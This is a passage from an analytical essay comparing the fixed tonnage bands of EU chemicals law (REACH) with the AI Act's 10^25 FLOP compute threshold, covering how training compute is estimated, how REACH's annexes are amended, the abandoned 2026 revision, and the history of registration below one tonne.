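# Fixed tonnage bands in EU chemicals law and adjustable compute thresholds in EU AI law

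## What do REACH's tonnage bands and the AI Act's compute threshold do?

REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals) is the European Union's general law on chemicals, and it covers most substances that companies make in the EU or import into it. The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Both laws use numerical thresholds to determine which companies must give the authorities information about their products. REACH's thresholds are based on how many tonnes of a substance a company makes or imports in a year, and the AI Act's threshold is based on how many arithmetic operations were used to train an AI model. Changing REACH's thresholds would take a new law from the European Parliament and the Council of member states, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, can change the AI Act's threshold without a new law.

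### Registration and the four bands

A company must register a substance with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) before making or importing one tonne or more of it a year. To register, the company submits a dossier that identifies the substance and reports its properties, and it must use those data to work out how people can handle the substance safely. ECHA's *Guidance in a Nutshell* (2017) places responsibility for safe use on industry, while ECHA and the other regulators concentrate on spot checks and especially problematic areas. Before issuing a registration number, ECHA checks every dossier, partly by hand, but only to confirm that it has received the required elements and the fee. It leaves the quality of the data to the later spot checks.

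Article 6 of REACH sets the one-tonne threshold for registration. The duty to register covers both hazardous and harmless substances, according to ECHA's *Guidance on registration* (2021). Some substances and uses are exempt, including radioactive materials, waste, medicines, food, and polymers, the long-chain substances that most plastics are made from.

From one tonne a year, volume determines how much data a company must submit. REACH has four tonnage bands: 1 to 10 tonnes a year, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000, and 1,000 or more. Each band includes its lower limit, so exactly 10 tonnes falls in the second. Under Article 12, each band adds the information listed in one more of the regulation's annexes: Annex VII from one tonne, Annex VIII from 10, Annex IX from 100 and Annex X from 1,000. For Annexes IX and X, the company submits testing proposals, which ECHA then examines.

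Each company, as a separate legal entity, adds up its tonnage over the calendar year. A company with three plants that each make 0.4 tonnes of a substance has made 1.2 tonnes and must register. An importer who brings in the same substance in several mixtures must add up the amounts in all of them. Exempt uses don't count. In one of ECHA's worked examples, a company makes 120 tonnes of magnesium hydroxide, of which 70 go into medicines and 50 into another product. Only the 50 tonnes count, so the company owes the data for the 10-to-100 band instead of the next one up.

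REACH applies its tonnage bands to each company's volume separately. If ten unrelated firms each make 0.9 tonnes of a substance, nine tonnes reach the market and no firm has to register. If each makes nine tonnes, 90 tonnes reach the market, and each firm has to submit only the data required for the lowest band.

### One substance at 0.8, 8 and 80 tonnes

Suppose a small company in the EU invents a paint additive and makes 0.8 tonnes of it in the first year. The company does not have to register the additive, so ECHA does not receive the standard set of data on it. REACH's bans and restrictions on particular substances still apply to the company.

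Orders grow, and the company plans to make 8 tonnes the next year. It must now register before its yearly volume reaches one tonne. Because the additive is new, the dossier must contain all the information in Annex VII, which covers physical and chemical hazards such as flammability, as well as harm to human health and the environment. Registrants of some older substances in the same band had to provide only the physical and chemical information, because those substances did not meet the criteria in Annex III. The standard data requirements are the same throughout the band, whether the company makes 2 tonnes or 8.

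At 80 tonnes, the company has passed the 10-tonne threshold, so it must provide the information required by Annex VIII as well as Annex VII. It must also carry out a chemical safety assessment, which covers the risks of making and using the additive and the measures that would control them, and record the result in a separate chemical safety report. As soon as it reaches the new band, the company must tell ECHA which additional information it needs. The next change would come at 100 tonnes, when it would have to submit testing proposals for Annex IX.

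The company can also move back down by updating its dossier to the lower band if sales fall to 6 tonnes. If ECHA is already evaluating the dossier, it asks for evidence of the volume in the preceding calendar year (*Tonnage band changes may now be taken into account during dossier evaluation*, 2022). The company has to act before ECHA sends it the adopted decision. After that, it must provide everything the decision lists.

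### General-purpose models and the 10^25 presumption

The AI Act's threshold applies to general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. The language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The test is only indicative, and the guidelines do not bind the courts.

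The provider of a general-purpose model is the company that puts it on the EU market under its own name. Every provider must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, although providers of free and open-source models can be exempt from some of these duties.

A second and heavier set of duties applies to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks that are specific to the most capable models and could significantly affect the EU market, for instance through widespread harm to public health or security. Article 51 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, puts a model in this group if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capabilities are difficult to measure,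 the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) FLOP in total.

Once a model meets the threshold, or once the provider knows that it will, the provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on these rules sets out what follows. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
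- assess and mitigate the systemic risks that could arise from developing, selling or using it;
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and misuse.

Open-source models are not exempt from these duties, which began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission set 2 August 2026 as the date it would start enforcing them with fines. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

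A provider may contest the presumption in its notification by arguing that its model, despite the FLOP count, falls short of the most advanced models and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission agrees, the duties stop applying when it tells the provider. If it disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a provider that does nothing in the meantime takes a legal risk. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, if the model's capabilities or impact equal those of the models above the threshold.

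### How to count a model's FLOP

There is a simple formula for the training compute of a language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and word fragments of its training text. The formula is based on the number of operations performed for each token during training. The model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The training program then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

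Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, apply the formula to Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta with 405 billion parameters. They arrive at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies about 15.6 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

A more detailed count, which accounts for the length of the training texts, gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. Both figures are about four times the threshold. The model would have crossed 10^25 after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through its training.

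The formula counts only "active" parameters because mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for any one token. For a model with 600 billion parameters that uses 40 billion per token, the parameter count in the formula is 40 billion.

A regulator can check the compute estimate against the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the duration of training and the share of peak speed that the chips achieved. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of nearly 10^15 operations per second. Erben and colleagues put the usual achieved share between 20% and 60%. At an assumed 40%, the chips would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which fits the two to four months that large training runs usually take. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators rely mainly on the hardware method, because it reveals less about how a company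 designs its models, and that providers report both figures so that regulators can spot any mismatch.

Calculating the total is easier than deciding which operations belong in it. The Act refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation, and a recital extends this to activities meant to improve the model before its release. Companies run experiments that fail, train smaller models to grade the answers of larger ones, and use existing models to write training text for new ones. Erben and colleagues would count computation that directly changes the released model's parameters, but not abandoned experiments. They would also exclude the computation used to generate reusable training text, although they concede that the recital lists synthetic data among the things that should count. Two honest providers could therefore report different totals for similar work, at least near the threshold.

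Modified models raise a similar problem, because many companies adapt models trained by others. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a company takes on a provider's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, a third is over 10^25 FLOP, so very few modifications are likely to exceed the threshold.

### Two proxies for risk

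REACH's tonnage bands and the AI Act's compute threshold are both proxy thresholds, which use an easily measured number in place of something harder to measure. REACH ultimately concerns the risk that a chemical poses, which depends on how harmful it is and how much of it reaches people and the environment. Tonnage is a proxy for the second factor, exposure, because companies know how much they produce long before anyone knows where it ends up. In the AI Act, training compute is a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk.

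The argument for using compute as a proxy is largely that it is convenient. Erben and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate it before training begins, that outsiders can check it without seeing the model's design, and that it tracks cost, so the duties fall on companies with large budgets. They consider it the best measure available before a model's release, but accept that its link to capability has weakened. One of their examples is Tülu 405B, a model from the research institute AllenAI, which went through a late training step that taught it to prefer the more useful of two answers. The step took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, around a hundred-thousandth of the original training, and raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. That gain is small, but such steps can improve particular skills much more than the average while adding very little to the FLOP count.

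Tonnage is also an imperfect guide to exposure. A tonne of a substance that never leaves a sealed reactor exposes hardly anyone, while a tonne in household sprays may expose thousands of people. REACH partly accounts for this by allowing companies to submit a reduced dossier for a substance they use only to make another one, under strictly controlled conditions.

| | REACH tonnage bands | AI Act compute threshold |
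|---|---|---|
| Steps | Four: 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes | One: 10^25 FLOP |
| What counts | One company's yearly flow of a substance | The total for one model |
| Effect of crossing | A firm duty to register or to add data | A presumption that the provider can rebut |
| Stands in for | Exposure, and so risk | Capability, and so risk |

The row on steps omits the 10^23 test, which comes from guidance on what counts as a general-purpose model and does not appear in Article 51. A REACH tonnage threshold is firm in that a company with two tonnes of a substance cannot avoid registering it by arguing that it is harmless. The company can still argue about what goes in the dossier, because the annexes let it omit or replace individual tests if it gives an accepted reason.

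A chemical company can leave a REACH tonnage band by producing less, because the bands are based on yearly volume. The AI Act's threshold is based on total training compute, which further training can only increase. A model above 10^25 FLOP therefore remains covered for as long as it is on the market, even if its abilities come to look ordinary beside newer models, unless the Commission accepts the provider's arguments or raises the threshold.

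## Why have the REACH tonnage bands stayed the same since 2006?

The limits of the tonnage bands are in the articles of REACH, which only the European Parliament and the Council can change. The Commission has never proposed new limits to them. The Commission can change the annexes more easily, and has often done so to alter the data that companies in each band must provide. It also spent more than five years preparing a wider revision of REACH, but dropped it in April 2026.

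### Limits in the articles, data in the annexes

An EU regulation usually has numbered articles, or enacting terms, that contain the main rights and duties, and annexes that contain technical detail such as lists of substances and tests. In the September 2025 consolidated text of REACH, *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), Article 6 contains the duty to register and Article 12 links tonnage to data. The tonnage limits also appear in the titles of the annexes, such as "one tonne or more" in the title of Annex VII.

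The Commission may amend an annex, including its title, but replacing "one tonne" with "100 kilograms" in the title of Annex VII would have very little effect. Article 6 would still require registration only from one tonne, so a company making 300 kilograms would have no dossier in which to put the data. Articles also set the 10-tonne limit for the chemical safety assessment (Article 14) and exempt polymers from registration (Article 2).

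The Commission has some indirect control over the thresholds, because it can move a test from one annex to another. For example, if it moved a toxicity test from Annex IX to Annex VIII, companies would have to supply the test from 10 tonnes a year instead of 100, although the limits of all four bands would stay the same. This method does not work for polymers or for quantities below one tonne, because companies do not have to register them.

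### How the Commission amends an annex

Article 131 of REACH allows amendments to the annexes under the "regulatory procedure with scrutiny" referred to in Article 133(4). This procedure is a form of "comitology", the EU's informal name for procedures in which a committee of member-state representatives supervises the Commission while it fills in or updates the details of a law. Its rules are in Article 5a of the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 28 June 1999* (1999). The Council added Article 5a in July 2006, five months before the EU adopted REACH. The EU repealed the Decision in 2011 but kept Article 5a in force for older laws that refer to it.

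An amendment normally goes through four steps:

1. The Commission drafts the amendment and submits it to the committee. A Commission representative chairs the meeting but has no vote.
2. The committee gives its opinion by qualified majority, which today means at least 55% of the member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.
3. If the committee approves the draft, the Commission sends it to Parliament and the Council, and each has three months to oppose it. The Council needs a qualified majority to do so, and Parliament needs a majority of all its members.
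4. If neither opposes the draft, the Commission adopts it. If either does, the Commission may not adopt it, although it can take an amended draft back to the committee or propose a law instead.

The procedure takes longer if the committee rejects the draft measure or fails to reach an opinion. The Commission must then submit the measure to the Council, which has two months to act and can block it by qualified majority. If the Council intends to adopt the measure, or lets the two months pass, the measure goes to Parliament, which can block it within four months of first receiving the proposal.

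Article 5a also contains a fast track for urgent cases, which lets the Commission adopt a measure before Parliament and the Council can object. The fast track does not seem to be available for the REACH annexes, because it is in paragraph 6 of Article 5a and Article 133(4) refers only to paragraphs 1 to 4.

The Decision limits the procedure to "non-essential elements" of a law and leaves the essential ones to Parliament and the Council. An annex amendment that transformed the registration system could be challenged on that ground even if it changed none of the articles.

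### What Parliament can still block

When the Commission turned to comitology in 2026, several reports described the move as a way to shut Parliament out. *Brussels prepares closed-door rewrite of EU chemical rules* (Weizman, 2026) said that the Commission was preparing to exclude Parliament from the reform. Mediafax's *Comisia Europeană se pregătește să schimbe legislația privind siguranța chimică*, a Romanian news report that relays Politico's coverage, described comitology as a way to avoid both Parliament and the Council.

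Taken literally, both descriptions are wrong, since either institution can veto an annex amendment. Parliament had wanted this power for years. In a report on the new procedure, the European Parliament (2006) called the ability to block measures it objects to the "key step forward" in the negotiations. In February 2020, it used its veto to block a draft REACH restriction on lead in PVC because of the exemptions for recycled material. The Commission did not adopt a revised version until 2023.

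Still, a veto gives Parliament much less power than it has in ordinary lawmaking, where it can rewrite a proposal. Under the scrutiny procedure, it can only accept or reject the Commission's text. The majority it needs to object is also hard to reach. Parliament has 720 seats, so an objection needs 361 votes, and an absence has the same effect as a vote against it.

Parliament must also argue that the draft exceeds the Commission's powers, conflicts with the aim or content of the law, or breaches the principle of subsidiarity (roughly, that the EU should act only where member states cannot do the job well enough themselves) or proportionality (roughly, that it should do no more than necessary). Members who thought a new test too expensive for small companies would have to argue that it was disproportionate. An objection should not come as a surprise, though, because the Commission has to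 send Parliament the committee's agendas, drafts and voting results as the work proceeds.

The EU has moved many of its laws to a newer system of delegated acts, which lets Parliament object on grounds outside these three categories. According to the European Parliament's *Adapting a number of legal acts to Articles 290 and 291 TFEU* (2019), a single regulation moved 64 laws off the scrutiny procedure in 2019. The consultancy FleishmanHillard notes that the EU's regulation on classifying and labelling chemicals switched to the new system that year, but REACH had yet to do so.

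### Larger dossiers in the same bands

The Commission has used its power over the annexes repeatedly, and some of the amendments changed what a tonnage band demands in practice.

The Cyprus Ministry of Labour and Social Insurance lists a 2015 regulation that introduced a new test for harm to fertility and offspring, the extended one-generation reproductive toxicity study. Until then, the standard test in the two upper bands had required laboratories to breed animals through two generations. The new study normally stops after one, which saves animals, but it can include extra examinations of the young animals' nervous and immune systems. A company making 500 tonnes of a substance stayed in the same band after the change, but it could face a different and potentially more informative test.

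In December 2018 the Commission adopted rules on nanoforms that affected all four bands. A nanoform is a form of a substance in which at least half of the particles measure between 1 and 100 nanometres in at least one dimension. Such particles can behave differently from larger particles of the same substance, and many dossiers contained little information about them. Since January 2020 companies have had to describe the nanoforms they make or import and provide safety data that cover them. A company making 8 tonnes a year of a pigment, partly as a nanoform, therefore had to add to its dossier even though its tonnage had not changed.

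A third amendment shows how quickly the procedure can work. The Council of the European Union's *Verordnung der Kommission zur Änderung der Anhänge VII bis XI* (2021) is the German version of a draft that the Commission sent to the Council on 9 February 2021. The draft covered the data requirements for all four bands and the general rules for departing from the standard tests, and was mainly meant to clarify what registrants had to submit. The Commission adopted it about four months later, in June. The whole process takes longer, since drafting and the committee stage come first, but it is still quick by the standards of EU legislation.

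These amendments probably made the fixed limits easier to tolerate. Many complaints about REACH concern the data, and the Commission could respond to some of them without a new law. But every amendment applied only to companies that already had to register.

### The reviews under Article 138

The legislators of 2006 expected parts of REACH to need review. Article 138 lists the reviews the Commission must carry out and specifies how it may act on each. The reviews most closely related to the tonnage bands are in the first three rows below.

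| Subject | Deadline | How the Commission may act |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical safety assessments for substances below 10 tonnes or outside registration | June 2019, or June 2014 for certain carcinogens and similar substances | Propose a law |
| Registration of some polymers | None | Propose a law, after a report and once there is a practical way to select them |
| Registration requirements from 1 to 10 tonnes | With the general report on how REACH is working | Propose a law |
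| Annexes I, IV and V | June 2008 | Amend the annexes |
| Annex XIII, on persistent and toxic substances | December 2008 | Amend the annex |
| Reproductive toxicity tests in Annex VIII | June 2019 | Amend the annex |

None of these reviews covers whether 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes are the right limits. The review of the lowest band comes closest, but the proposals listed for it would change the information that companies provide within the band. The first review covers substances that do not need registration, including those below one tonne, but only to consider whether companies should carry out safety assessments for them. The Commission also does not have to act after a review. Under Article 138, it "may" present proposals, and it must consider costs to companies alongside benefits to health and the environment.

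The annex reviews led to changes fairly soon. *Original text of the REACH regulation and its amendments* (2022), a list by IFA, the German accident insurers' institute for occupational safety, includes a 2008 regulation amending Annexes IV and V and a 2011 regulation amending Annex I. The European Commission worked on these reviews with member states and other interested parties, mostly in a subgroup of the national authorities for REACH.

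The review of the 1-to-10-tonne band took much longer and led to no proposal. The consultancy RPA did most of the analysis, which it describes in *REACH Article 138 1-10 tonnes reviews*. It completed a first study for the Commission in 2012. In December 2013 the Commission hired it again to develop options for requiring more data and to estimate the cost of extending safety assessments to substances in this band that cause cancer, genetic damage or reproductive harm. The Commission then picked five of the data options for a third study.

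For that study, RPA built a Monte Carlo model, which repeats a calculation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs to produce a range of results. RPA used it to estimate how many hazardous substances each option would detect, how useful the data would be to regulators, how many cases of disease or environmental damage the option might prevent, and how much registration would cost. RPA also considered each company's total cost, since one company may have to register many low-volume substances. This matters for small and specialised producers, whose costs would depend more on how many different products they make than on their total output.

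RPA presented the results to the expert group of national authorities in March 2017, five years after the first study. It could say only that the Commission might use the work in a future impact assessment and public consultation.

The Commission published its two general reviews of REACH in 2013 and 2018. In the first, it concluded that the law was working well and that, although some adjustments might be useful, it would not propose changes to the enacting terms, partly because companies needed stable and predictable legislation. In the second, it again proposed no changes to the enacting terms. Neither review led to a proposal on low tonnages.

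The legal status of the bands does not fully explain why they have stayed the same. The data requirements for the lowest band are in Annex VII, which the Commission can amend by comitology, so it could have required more data from companies making 1 to 10 tonnes without amending the articles. It may have hesitated because Article 138 mentions "legislative proposals" for this band, which suggests that Parliament and the Council wanted to decide this themselves. But the wording doesn't clearly rule out the annex route, and lawyers writing about REACH in 2026 still treated it as open. The cost to companies, and disagreement over whether the benefits justified it, probably mattered at least as much as the procedure.

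### The revision of 2020 to 2026

The best opportunity to change the bands came with the Chemicals Strategy for Sustainability, published on 14 October 2020, in which the Commission announced a revision of REACH. According to *Report on the EU REACH rapporteurship* (Kostić and Koekkoek, 2025), by two members of the Dutch parliament who followed the revision for their committee, its main aim was to better protect people and the environment, and its many specific goals came partly from the 2018 review. The ideas under discussion included extending the registration requirements for low tonnages, registering polymers, and adding a safety margin for the combined effects of different chemicals.

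The Commission postponed its proposal to revise REACH several times. The new Commission that took office in December 2024 kept the revision in its plans, but now wanted mainly to simplify the rules and make the chemical industry more competitive. Jessika Roswall, the environment commissioner, and Stéphane Séjourné, the vice-president for industrial strategy, shared responsibility for the chemicals package.

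In July 2025 the Commission published an action plan for the chemical industry and proposals to simplify other chemicals laws. The National Law Review reported that the REACH proposal was still due in the last quarter of the year. Kostić and Koekkoek expected it to have two parts. Parliament and the Council would negotiate the first, and committees would handle the second, which would amend the annexes. So the Commission was already planning to use comitology for part of the reform while it still intended to propose a new law.

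The proposal then failed an internal check. The National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026), a note by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, reports that the Commission produced a first version in September 2025 and that the Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected it on 26 September. The Board, which is part of the Commission, assesses the quality of the evidence behind planned laws. After a rejection, officials normally have to improve their analysis and resubmit it, so the decision did not by itself end the revision, but it made the 2025 timetable very hard to keep.

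The Commission said little in early 2026 about its plans for the REACH revision. On 4 March Séjourné and Šefčovič (2026) sent the Dutch parliament a general reply that welcomed its support for combining competitiveness, simplification and protection but did not mention any plan to abandon the revision. Two weeks later Weizman reported that the Commission was about to give up the six-year project and use comitology instead. According to Mediafax, Roswall said publicly that a full revision was still possible but acknowledged that the Commission was exploring what it could do within the existing regulation. She and Séjourné had also been sounding out the main political groups in Parliament.

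On 27 April 2026 Roswall told Parliament's environment committee that the Commission would not propose a revision. According to CDX's *No REACH Revision for Now* (2026), she said that businesses and citizens needed certainty and predictability, and that a major rewrite of the law would not help. The Commission would try to simplify REACH through the annexes and other existing mechanisms, and would strengthen enforcement, including checks on products at the EU's borders.

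How final this decision is is not entirely clear. Squire Patton Boggs wrote that the Commission had set the revision aside, while *EU REACH regulation* (Ranger, 2026) described the plans as on hold. CDX reports that the Commission considered a full revision inappropriate "at this point in time", so a later Commission could try again.

### Why so few people wanted to reopen the law

The Commission's stated reason in 2026 was close to the one it had given in 2013. Predictability benefits companies, which may spend years generating data for a dossier and do not want the requirements to change halfway through. But six years of announcements and delays had also created uncertainty, and by 2026 the Commission could remove some of it by cancelling its own plan.

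Kostić and Koekkoek found that Cefic, the European chemical industry's trade association, had been willing a few years earlier to make concessions on low tonnages, polymers and combined effects, but was much less willing by 2025. They connect this change with geopolitical developments and recent reports on strengthening the European single market. The Dutch chemical industry association, VNCI, told them that many companies were in difficulty and that chemicals legislation had become far too complicated. It also argued that data collection under REACH had already brought significant progress.

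The Dutch parliamentary committee was less favourable about the data, arguing in its letter to the Commission that REACH's information requirements were insufficient to identify certain hazardous properties, and that registrations therefore often did not show whether a substance had them. This is at least partly compatible with VNCI's point, since companies have submitted a great deal of information since 2008 but regulators can still lack the particular tests they need. The committee suggested making the annexes less ambiguous, which the Commission could do without a new law.

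Squire Patton Boggs singles out Germany as a member state that pressed the Commission before the April announcement. The Dutch committee wanted a revision that combined simplification with better protection where possible, so not every national government and parliament opposed reopening REACH.

Environmental groups supported a revision if it kept to the aims of the 2020 strategy. The European Environmental Bureau, a federation of environmental organisations, argued that the chemical industry would need to become less toxic to remain competitive in the long run. Women Engage for a Common Future, another campaign group, supported simplifying REACH if this made it easier for governments to regulate harmful substances, but did not want simplification to make the strategy less ambitious.

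Supporters of stricter rules could not choose which articles Parliament and the Council would change once the Commission had made a proposal, and by 2025 the political mood in both institutions had moved towards deregulation. Mediafax reports that left-wing groups in Parliament warned that reopening REACH might weaken health and environmental standards, while groups closer to industry feared the economic effects of a full reform. Members with opposite aims could therefore accept comitology. For the left, keeping the existing law was safer than risking a worse one, even if this meant giving up the improvements they had wanted.

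I think this is the most convincing explanation for why the revision failed, although it relies on second-hand reports of what the groups told the Commission. It also helps explain why the bands have lasted so long.

 A fixed limit can survive without much support if each side fears what the other would do with a chance to change it.

### Annex changes since April 2026

The decision to change REACH through its annexes narrowed the choice of reforms. Squire Patton Boggs concluded that polymer registration and changes to the registration and authorisation procedures appeared to be ruled out, but that the Commission could still propose requiring more data for the low tonnage bands. The firm also warned companies not to assume that annex amendments would be minor, noting that the Commission had added new hazard classes to the EU's regulation on classifying and labelling chemicals by amending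 an annex.

Progress since then has been slow. National Law Review's *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?*, published after 19 August 2026, reports that it was not yet clear which of the Commission's earlier ideas it would pursue. The Commission's environment department had just drawn attention to research in favour of a mixture assessment factor, the safety margin that the 2020 strategy had proposed for the combined effects of chemicals. REACH mostly assesses substances one at a time, although people are exposed to many at once. The version in this research would set an acceptable level of risk for the whole mixture and divide it among the substances according to how much each contributes. However, promoting research is not the same as proposing an amendment, and EU law does not currently require such a factor.

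As of early October 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published a draft amendment on data for the 1-to-10-tonne band. If it does produce one, the draft will need the committee's support or the Council's consent, and Parliament can veto it.

Parliament and the Council have meanwhile been working on a narrower law. The July 2026 text of the Council of the European Union's *Regulation on the European Chemicals Agency* (2026) amends REACH and three other regulations. The Commission had proposed the law a year earlier to strengthen ECHA's governance and finances. Ordinary legislation can therefore change the articles of REACH, even in a year when the Commission decided against a general revision.

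## Should substances made in quantities below one tonne be registered?

Before REACH, a company in the EU had to report a new substance to a national authority once it sold about 10 kilograms a year, a hundredth of today's threshold. The Commission raised the threshold so that companies and authorities could turn to the far larger number of old substances that nobody had systematically tested. Environmental groups disliked the change. The arguments for lowering the threshold again are that some substances can do harm in small amounts and that there is a gap in how REACH counts volume.

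### Notification from 10 kilograms

The earlier rules were in Directive 67/548/EEC, a 1967 law on dangerous substances. *Council Directive 92/32/EEC* (1992), its seventh amendment, set the thresholds that REACH later replaced. These thresholds applied only to "new" substances, those not on the EU market by 18 September 1981. Older substances were exempt from notification at any volume.

The yearly volume of a new substance determined how much its manufacturer or importer had to report, as it does under REACH, but the thresholds started much lower. Below 10 kilograms, the law treated the substance as already notified, although member states could ask for some basic information. The company had to submit a short dossier from 10 kilograms and a longer one from 100. At one tonne it had to submit a full notification, with a standard package of tests called the "base set". National authorities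 could demand further studies at 10 tonnes, normally had to demand them at 100, and drew up a programme of long-term studies at 1,000.

Most of these thresholds also had a cumulative version, set at five times the yearly figure. A company selling 900 kilograms a year stayed below the one-tonne yearly threshold, but its total sales would pass 5 tonnes in the sixth year, and it had to submit a full notification before then. Under REACH, no cumulative threshold applies to this company, so it can keep selling 900 kilograms a year indefinitely without registering.

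The company normally had to wait 30 days after a reduced notification before selling the substance, and 60 days after a full one. If it could not complete the label because tests were missing, the label had to carry the warning "Caution — substance not yet fully tested".

### Why the Commission chose one tonne

The European Commission first set out the plan for REACH in a 2001 White Paper, *Strategy for a future Chemicals Policy*. The Commission acknowledged that the rules for new substances had produced substantial and reliable knowledge. However, those rules did not cover older substances, which made up more than 99% of the volume on the market. Companies had notified about 2,700 new substances since 1981, while the inventory of older ones had 100,106 entries. The Commission estimated that about 30,000 of the older substances were sold in quantities above one tonne per producer. Authorities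 had selected about 140 for a full risk assessment and had finished only a small number.

National officials were spending much of their time checking notifications of new substances, some of them sold by the kilogram. The Commission proposed to put old and new substances under one system. To free some of the staff that companies and authorities would need for this, it also proposed ending notification for quantities between 10 kilograms and one tonne.

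New substances already needed the base set of data at one tonne. The Commission kept one tonne as the entry point to the new system but raised the threshold for the base set to 10 tonnes, which reduced the data requirements for new substances both below and above one tonne.

| Yearly volume per company | New substances under the 1992 directive | All substances under the 2001 plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 kg | Short dossier | No registration |
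| 100 kg to 1 tonne | Longer, but still reduced, dossier | No registration |
| 1 to 10 tonnes | Base set | Basic data, with tests generally limited to in vitro methods |
| 10 to 100 tonnes | Base set, and further tests if the authority asked | Base set |
| 100 to 1,000 tonnes | Tests for long-term effects | Tests for long-term effects, tailored to the substance |
| 1,000 tonnes or more | Further long-term tests | Further long-term tests, tailored to the substance |

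In vitro tests use cells or tissue in the laboratory instead of live animals.

The other argument for one tonne was innovation. Cefic, the European industry association, complained in *CEFIC supports objectives of the white paper on the EU Chemicals Policy* that Europe had admitted 90% fewer new substances than the United States over the previous 20 years. Erkki Liikanen, the commissioner for enterprise, made the same argument when he presented the REACH proposal in October 2003. He predicted that the higher threshold would increase research and make the industry more competitive, according to *Revision of EU chemical legislation set to boost innovation, says Liikanen*, a report by CORDIS, the EU's research news service. According to the same report, many experts believed that the 10-kilogram rule had encouraged companies to keep using untested chemicals from before 1981 because that was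 easier and cheaper.

This last point is persuasive, but it only partly supports a higher threshold. Companies preferred old substances because they escaped the tests. Applying the same 10-kilogram rule to both groups would also have removed that advantage, though at enormous cost. Cefic's comparison with the United States is even weaker evidence about the threshold, because American law did not require a standard set of tests before a new substance went on sale, and so differed from European law in much more than the threshold.

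In October 2001 the European Parliament's environment committee called for a simplified registration of substances below one tonne by 2012, in a report by the Swedish Green Inger Schörling. Authorities would screen these substances before 2008, and any that gave cause for concern would need a full registration. The European Parliament's *Human health, environment, sustainable development* (2001) summarises the committee's position. A month later the full Parliament adopted the report by 242 votes to 196, but backed the one-tonne threshold and rejected an additional register below it. The law firm CMS noted in *European Commission chemicals white paper* that raising the threshold from 10 kilograms had caused some concern among environmentalists.

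In the summer of 2003, the Commission consulted the public on a draft. It asked whether the system would work in practice, having already ruled out reopening its scope. It received more than 6,000 responses, 42% of them from industry. According to the Commission's account in EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2003)644-1* (2003), companies, some member states and foreign trade partners worried about excessive costs, especially for low-volume chemicals and small firms. The Commission responded by reducing the tests required between 1 and 10 tonnes and dropping the chemical safety report for that band.

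In the White Paper, the Commission had wanted companies to generate the necessary safety data for substances below one tonne too, and to keep the records available. The 2003 draft contained a general duty of care, but industry feared unlimited liability claims, and the Commission replaced it with a statement of principles. In its *Extended Impact Assessment* (2003), the Commission argued that lighter rules for low volumes would help small companies without weakening the protection of health and the environment. This is hard to accept for new substances between 10 kilograms and one tonne, because authorities stood to lose a dossier they had been receiving. The claim makes more sense for the system as a whole, since data on 30,000 older substances were probably worth more than the dossiers given up.

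### Ten importers and nine tonnes

Suppose ten unrelated importers each buy 0.9 tonnes a year of the same new solvent from one manufacturer in Japan, so that nine tonnes enter the EU every year. REACH counts each company's volume separately, so none of the ten has to register, although a single importer of all nine tonnes would have to.

The 1992 directive handled this case better. Each importer would have had to notify, with at least a reduced dossier. Because the solvent came from a single manufacturer outside the EU, the national authorities and the Commission would also have added up the importers' volumes, and the importers would have shared the duty to carry out further tests. At nine tonnes a year, the group would have stayed below the 10-tonne annual threshold, but its cumulative total would have passed 50 tonnes in the sixth year, and the authority could then have demanded more studies.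 The directive also left a gap, because it did not pool the volumes of ten importers who each bought from a different manufacturer.

In 2001, the Commission proposed letting authorities require more tests when the combined volume of all producers and importers went well beyond the next threshold for a single company. REACH keeps a weaker version of this idea. Under Article 44, the criteria for choosing substances for closer evaluation include aggregated tonnage, but this total counts only registered volumes, so ten companies at 0.9 tonnes each would add nothing to it.

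Lowering the threshold would shrink this gap but not close it. If registration started at 100 kilograms, a hundred importers could still bring in the same nine tonnes unregistered, at 90 kilograms each. That is much less likely, but a rule that adds volumes together would deal with the problem more directly.

### Potency, particle size and carcinogens

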